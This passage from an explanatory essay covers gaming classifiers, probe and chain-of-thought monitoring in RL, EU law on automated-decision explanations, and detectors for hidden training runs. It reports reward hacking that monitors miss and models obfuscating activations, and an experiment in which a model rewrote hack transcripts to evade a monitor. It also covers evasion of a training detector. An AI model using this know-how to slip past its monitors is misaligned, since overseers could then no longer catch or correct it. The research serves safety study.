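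reward × gradient of log P(text),

where P(text) is the probability that the model writes that text. The reward, including the probe's penalty, enters this formula as a single number. A penalty therefore makes the text less likely, but nothing in the formula indicates how the model could write the same text with different activations. The experiments agree with this. Activations drifted away from the probe during reinforcement learning with or without the penalty, which only encouraged the model to change what it wrote.

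*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports results that are harder to fit into this account. Training models to evade a probe did change their activations, most of all in the early layers and near the layer that the probe read. The changes near the probe could mean that training found a way to avoid that probe in particular, or they could arise because a change made just before the probe has less chance to fade before the probe reads it. Retraining the probe on examples from a model trained to evade it partly restored its performance, which stopped improving once these examples made up 5 per cent of the training data.

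In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models became honest when the probe's penalty was large enough and a second penalty strongly discouraged changes from their original behaviour. This fits the inequality above. The second penalty limits both new excuses and drifting activations, which keeps q, the chance of detecting concealed cheating, from falling towards zero, so a large λ can deter cheating. But developers use reinforcement learning to change the model, and a penalty on all change also hinders the changes they want. It is also uncertain how far a result from one coding environment applies to a model that could hide its cheating in many other ways.

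### Using a probe to reward honesty

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue for using internal signals as rewards. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to reduce false claims in long answers from a small open model, Gemma 3 12B. They estimate that checking the claims one by one with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000 over 300 steps of training, compared with $3,800 for probes.

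The researchers started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini picked out the factual claims in the model's answers and checked them, which provided labels for training two probes. One locates claims in an answer, and the other estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, correct or retract it.

Two more probes then score the correction or retraction, and the reward is

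probe score × legibility × relevance.

A frozen copy of the original model judges the last two. The probes that provide the reward read this copy's activations as it processes the text, not the activations of the model being trained.

With the whole system running and the best of 32 attempts chosen for each correction, false claims fell by 58 per cent. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have reduced false claims later in the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Even without training, the probes and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31 per cent.

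Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had learned to evade the probes. After training, it made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't become vague. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9 per cent of the time. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, though they say further training might change this.

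The frozen copy removes one way of hiding, because the model in training can change the copy's activations only by writing different text. That text can still mislead the copy, for example with a false correction that sounds convincing. Prasad and colleagues probably couldn't detect this where Gemini made the same mistakes as the probes, since Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the results.

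The task was also easier than the one in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, because nothing in the reward favoured false claims. This made s − h in the inequality close to zero, where even a small penalty can work. A model that has to pass coding tests, however, can get a lot of reward by cheating. *Features as Rewards* is good evidence that internal signals can be safe rewards when the rest of the reward doesn't favour the bad behaviour, but it doesn't show what would happen if the rest did favour it.

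### Keeping monitors out of training

Anthropic says that it didn't train Mythos Preview against any monitor of the model's reasoning or activations, apart from the accident and some early training data that it had filtered with access to the reasoning. It did act on what its monitors found. For example, engineers would repair a faulty test if a monitor flagged the model for exploiting it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that this can still favour hacks that monitors miss. If engineers repair every fault that a model exploits openly, later models will train on the faults that were exploited silently. Anthropic tries to limit the problem by looking for the root cause of each serious failure and by keeping three things separate: the monitoring that first revealed the failure, a small test for developing the remedy, and the training data. It also admits to leaving some failures alone,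 such as a tendency towards whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied their causes well enough.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Most people who use a reasoning model never see its full reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in 2024, citing user experience, its competitive position and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Competitors can train their own models on published reasoning, and researchers have found that attackers can sometimes use a model's visible safety reasoning to get past its safeguards.

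Another reason for a company to hide a model's reasoning is to keep it useful for monitoring. If customers could read every line, the company would be under pressure to keep the reasoning polite and on topic, and the easiest way to do that would be to train it. Hiding the reasoning lets the company avoid training it. A separate model can write a presentable summary, so that only the summary has to please customers.

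Google and Anthropic both provide summaries of their models' reasoning. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, explains that each step of Gemini's reasoning comes with an encrypted record and, optionally, a summary. Developers can pass the record back to the model but can't read it.

Outside researchers lose the chance to check what a company says about its models if they can see only summaries of the models' reasoning. A summary may leave out the sentence that mattered, and the reasoning itself may already be incomplete. To repeat Google's count of silent hacks, a researcher would need the original reasoning, the solutions and several versions of the model from the same training run.

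A company that reports an accident may still withhold the facts that outsiders need to judge the accident. Redwood Research's estimate of the damage at OpenAI depended on the amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. OpenAI's staff added information to their article to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but the reviewer says the published evidence still wouldn't convince anyone who suspected the company of choosing it selectively.

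### Can a future model read about its monitors?

Companies and researchers publish a good deal about how their monitors work, and later models may train on it. These publications are like any other published rule, except that a model may learn from them without anyone deciding to show them to it. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with invented documents show that a model can learn what a grader prefers from its training data and act on it. But they used thousands of documents written for that purpose, and a few research papers among trillions of words would presumably have a much weaker effect.

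Developers can keep some texts out of training with canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that mark a file so that filters can remove it. Anthropic uses these to exclude public alignment tests. But the filters miss copies of a test that omit the string, as well as news stories and forum posts about the test.

A model that knows a monitor reads its reasoning can use that knowledge only if it can control what it writes there. OpenAI has studied whether models can deliberately reshape their reasoning when they know it is being monitored, since this could make them look safer than they are. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Gemini models generally show more control than OpenAI's on a benchmark for this ability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the most of any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released that model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

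Anthropic has tested how far information about a monitor helps a model to evade it. The monitor, which looks for misbehaviour in training transcripts, caught about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as a severe problem. The hacks it missed included doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably caught so that they were less likely to be detected.

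With one attempt and no feedback, the model reduced detection rates by 1 to 60 per cent, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts over ten rounds, reading the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 per cent of the hacks below the threshold. Reading the reasoning may have helped, but so may the extra attempts, and Anthropic didn't test 50 attempts with verdicts alone. A model that had only read about the monitor in its training data would be closer to the first case, since it would have no feedback on its attempts.

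## Keeping the criteria secret, and building checks that survive disclosure

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. A modern key might be a random number with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so knowing the method barely helps someone who has to guess the key. If a key leaks, its owner can generate another in a moment and keep using the same cipher securely, whereas replacing a leaked method that had to stay secret means inventing a new one.

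### Does a classifier have a key?

A secret works as a key if outsiders can't infer it from the system's behaviour and the owner can replace it without making the system worse. Most of what a classifier's owner might hide fails at least one of these conditions. The lender in section 2 chose its weights because they predict repayment, so any replacement would probably predict it less well. The lender could change its threshold more easily, but an applicant who knows the weights can work out the new threshold from about ten verdicts.

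A driving theory test has something closer to a key. The syllabus is public, and only the questions are secret. Imagine a bank of 1,000 questions with four options each, from which the examiners draw 50 at random for each candidate. The pass mark is 43. A cheat who has the answers to a share p of the bank, and guesses the rest, gets on average

50 × (p + (1 − p)/4)

questions right. That reaches 43 when p is about 0.81, so the cheat has to memorise some 813 answers, which may be no easier than learning the syllabus. If every candidate got the same 50 questions, 41 leaked answers would be enough.

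This key becomes less secret each time it is used. If candidates remembered every question they saw, 33 of them could together expose about 81 per cent of the bank. The examiners have to keep writing new questions, which is much more work than generating a random number. Memorising 813 answers is hard for a learner but easy for a language model, so a test for models needs questions they have never seen.

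The practical driving test needs almost no secrecy. Everyone knows that the examiner looks for safe speeds and proper use of the mirrors, and the easiest way to show both for 40 minutes is to be able to drive. Passing still doesn't quite guarantee good driving, because a candidate can turn their head towards a mirror without looking in it, or drive well only while the examiner is in the car.

Remedies for gaming differ in which premise of the case against disclosure they remove:

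| Premise | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier has a gap | Check something closer to the target property | Editors check whether a source supports a claim, as well as how the claim is worded |
| The explanation makes the gap easier to find | Tell people less | A login page gives one message for every failure |
| The reader can act on it cheaply | Ask for evidence that is harder to fake | A lender asks for a year of bank statements |
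| The reader gains from the score and not from the target property | Change what a good score brings | A developer leaves a model's reasoning unpenalised |

### Coarse reasons, slow answers and noise

An owner can estimate how much a reason reveals. If the lender only approves or refuses, an applicant needs at least 18 decisions to learn which three of the lender's 100 features matter. If each refusal comes with one of eight stock reasons, there are nine possible replies, including approval, and six replies could be enough. Fewer stock reasons would reveal less but also help honest people less, as the tests of FORK with a fixed refusal message showed.

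Limits on the number of applications work in a similar way. Someone who knows which three features matter needs about 30 verdicts to find the weights, which would take 15 years at two applications a year. But 30 people who share their results could find them much sooner. The German campaign to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's credit score tried to do this. Limits work best against attacks that need millions of queries. They don't help if the first explanation reveals the whole rule, as the nearest counterfactual almost does for a linear classifier.

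Delaying the verdict also slows trial and error, but an honest applicant who mistyped her income has to wait just as long as a cheat. Delay can preserve false beliefs too, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Adding random noise to explanations can limit what each one reveals. The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy. Data scientists normally use it to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, which doesn't hide a classifier's rule. An owner could adapt it to do so by requiring that, for any two rules r and r′ that the classifier might be using, and any set S of possible explanations,

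Pr[explanation in S, given r] ≤ e^ε × Pr[explanation in S, given r′].

When ε is small, every explanation is about equally likely under both rules, so the reader learns little about which one is in use.

Suppose a lender tells applicants how much more they need to save, and the true figure could be anywhere from £0 to £5,000, depending on the rule. To hide the rule, the standard method adds noise with an average size of £5,000/ε. With ε = 1, the advice is wrong by £5,000 on average, which makes it useless to someone who needs another £1,333. With ε = 5, the average error falls to £1,000, but some answers are up to 148 times as likely under one rule as under another, so the noise no longer hides much. Anyone who averages 100 answers with independent noise can cut the typical error to a tenth, so the lender would also have to limit questions or repeat the same noisy answer each time.

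### What people lose when they get no reasons

Secrecy doesn't stop people from inferring criteria from verdicts, as Dana Simmons did from her son's history marks. It mostly disadvantages people who have few verdicts to learn from. It can make a classifier less accurate, because qualified people who misjudge a hidden threshold may fail to meet it. This loss of accuracy is called the "price of opacity". Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice bad design.

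Someone who gets no reasons may be unable to show that a decision was wrong. In the case that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it gave her a score that implied very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Neither explained the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done its duty.

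### What EU law requires

A court in Vienna then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose. The Vienna court's expert thought the customer should get the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a year's worth of scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the answer.

The Court's judgment in case C-203/22 gave her a right to an explanation but not necessarily to the formula. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court held that this means a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The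 words "actually applied" should also rule out a plausible rationale that doesn't match how the classifier reached its verdict.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For a simple classifier, this kind of counterfactual can reveal more than the Court seems to have had in mind. A lender with a linear rule could lawfully withhold the formula but reveal most of it in the explanation. Real credit models are often more complicated, and a statement about one or two factors would reveal less.

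A company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The judgment doesn't discuss gaming, but this procedure suits companies that worry about it, because a judge who reads the whole rule gains nothing from a high score. Outsiders can scrutinize the rule without every applicant learning how to game it, although the customer has to rely on someone else's reading.

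The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires online platforms to give users reasons for restrictions. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies when a service that hosts users' content removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The service must state the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how to appeal. The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and let the user appeal effectively. The duty doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform can block spam without telling the sender why.

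Only one of these laws has an explicit exception for manipulation. EU Regulation 2019/1150 requires online marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters that determine their rankings and how much these matter. According to its preamble, sellers are expected to use this information to improve their products or how they present them. Under Article 5(6), companies don't have to disclose their algorithms or any information that "with reasonable certainty" would enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

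This exception is narrow, because a mere possibility of manipulation isn't enough and the harm has to fall on consumers, not just on the company. The preamble adds that commercial interests should never justify refusing to disclose the main parameters. A search engine could therefore disclose that it counts links from other sites while withholding the details that would help someone to fake those links.

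The exception may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that one part would largely repeal Regulation 2019/1150, on the grounds that the Digital Services Act has made much of it redundant. The same part would let companies refuse or charge for abusive requests for personal data. The changes were still a proposal in late October 2026, as the Council of the EU had announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A draft report from the European Parliament largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

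Another part of the package became law in July 2026. As Rijo explains, it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Held-out graders and rotating criteria

If owners have to disclose much of their criteria anyway, they need checks that still work afterwards. A developer can train a model with one grader and evaluate it with a second that never affects training, as the rubric experiments did with their reference judges. Because the second grader provides no reward, training can't push the model towards that grader's mistakes. But the second grader doesn't help where it makes the same mistakes as the first, and a reward-seeking model may still tailor its output to any grader it expects.

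A held-out grader also becomes less reliable as a developer reuses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest with the held-out grader. If measurement error has a standard deviation of two points, the winner will seem about 3.7 points better than average by luck. A developer who repeats this many times is slowly optimising against the held-out grader, and needs another one for the final evaluation.

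Rotating criteria are closer to Kerckhoffs's idea. A school might have 20 criteria for essays and check five each time. If it always checks the same five, a pupil who learns which five they are can ignore the other 15. If it draws five at random for each essay, a pupil who neglects any five of the 20 will pass all five checks only 19 per cent of the time. The school can then publish the whole list, because only the next draw has to stay secret. Rubric Dropout applies a similar idea to training.

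Rotation doesn't catch faults that none of the 20 criteria covers, and it doesn't stop pupils from satisfying a criterion with a stock sentence. It also makes marks depend partly on luck, since two pupils with equally good essays may be marked on different criteria. That may be acceptable for homework, but it is hard to defend in loan decisions.

### Checking outcomes and changing incentives

The most direct way to shrink the gap is to check the outcome itself. A wellness programme could test members' fitness instead of counting the steps on a tracker. Such checks are often expensive, but an owner may not need many. Let G be what someone gains by gaming if nobody checks, F what they lose if a check catches them, and a the chance of a check. If a check always catches gaming, then gaming doesn't pay when

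a > G / (G + F).

If a person gains £500 by cheating undetected and loses £4,500 when caught, checking slightly more than one person in ten is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. The owner can announce this policy without weakening it, as long as nobody can predict who will be checked next. If checks sometimes accuse honest people, a large penalty becomes hard to justify.

Outcomes can arrive too late or not at all. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Some apparent outcomes, such as passed coding tests and the flags in ExploitGym, are only signs of success, and a model can fake them.

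Asking for evidence that is harder to fake can work without measuring the outcome, but honest people must supply it too. Bank statements are a nuisance for a salaried applicant and may be a serious obstacle for someone paid in cash. Changing what people gain from a score avoids this problem where possible. A pupil has little reason to game a practice test that doesn't count towards a grade, so a school can explain every mark on it.

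### Testing a detector against someone who knows how it works

An owner who follows Kerckhoffs's principle should test a classifier against opponents who know how it works and can adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models this way and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Earlier tests, which relied on fixed or weak attacks, had put the attack success rate near zero for most of these defences.

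Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a detector that classifies whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as running a finished one. Regulators might use it to enforce proposed rules that would restrict large training runs or require developers to report them. The detector uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, without inspecting the model or its data. It classified 98.2 per cent of its 30-second samples correctly. It mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training, so a regulator watching 10,000 chips doing other work could have about 300 false alarms at any moment.

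The researchers acted as both evader and defender for five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, tried them on the existing detector and then retrained it. In the fifth round, the evader could study the detector's internal workings. The table shows how often the detector caught disguised training, as a range across evasion strategies.

| Round | Before retraining | Retrained on the same strategies | Retrained only on other strategies |
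|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, full access to the detector | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

By the fourth round, the detector caught even the most successful new strategy 71 per cent of the time. With full access, the evader found a strategy that the detector caught only 6 per cent of the time. The strategies changed as well as the access, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of access alone. But it suggests that four rounds of hardening had protected the detector mainly against people who didn't know how it worked.

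Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, because the detector recovered each time they retrained it. The last column is the best evidence, since it covers strategies the detector hadn't seen in training. But the strategies in the fifth round were designed to beat the previous detector, and nobody then gave an evader full access to the retrained one, which is the test Kerckhoffs's principle calls for. The results for several chips are more encouraging, and they matter most because large models need many chips. However, those strategies also date from before the round with full access.

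The detector should remain useful after disclosure for longer than a list of stock phrases, because it measures the energy that training physically requires. Working out how to adjust a model takes about twice as much computation as running it, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as just processing it. A developer who knows this can train more slowly but can't avoid using the extra energy. But energy use alone doesn't prove that a chip is training, since a chip that processes three times as much text without training uses about the same amount.

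The detector also has to receive genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents tampering and signs each reading with a secret key, so nobody can substitute readings from an innocent job. With that protection, they are willing to publish the detector, and they have invited other researchers to try to defeat it.
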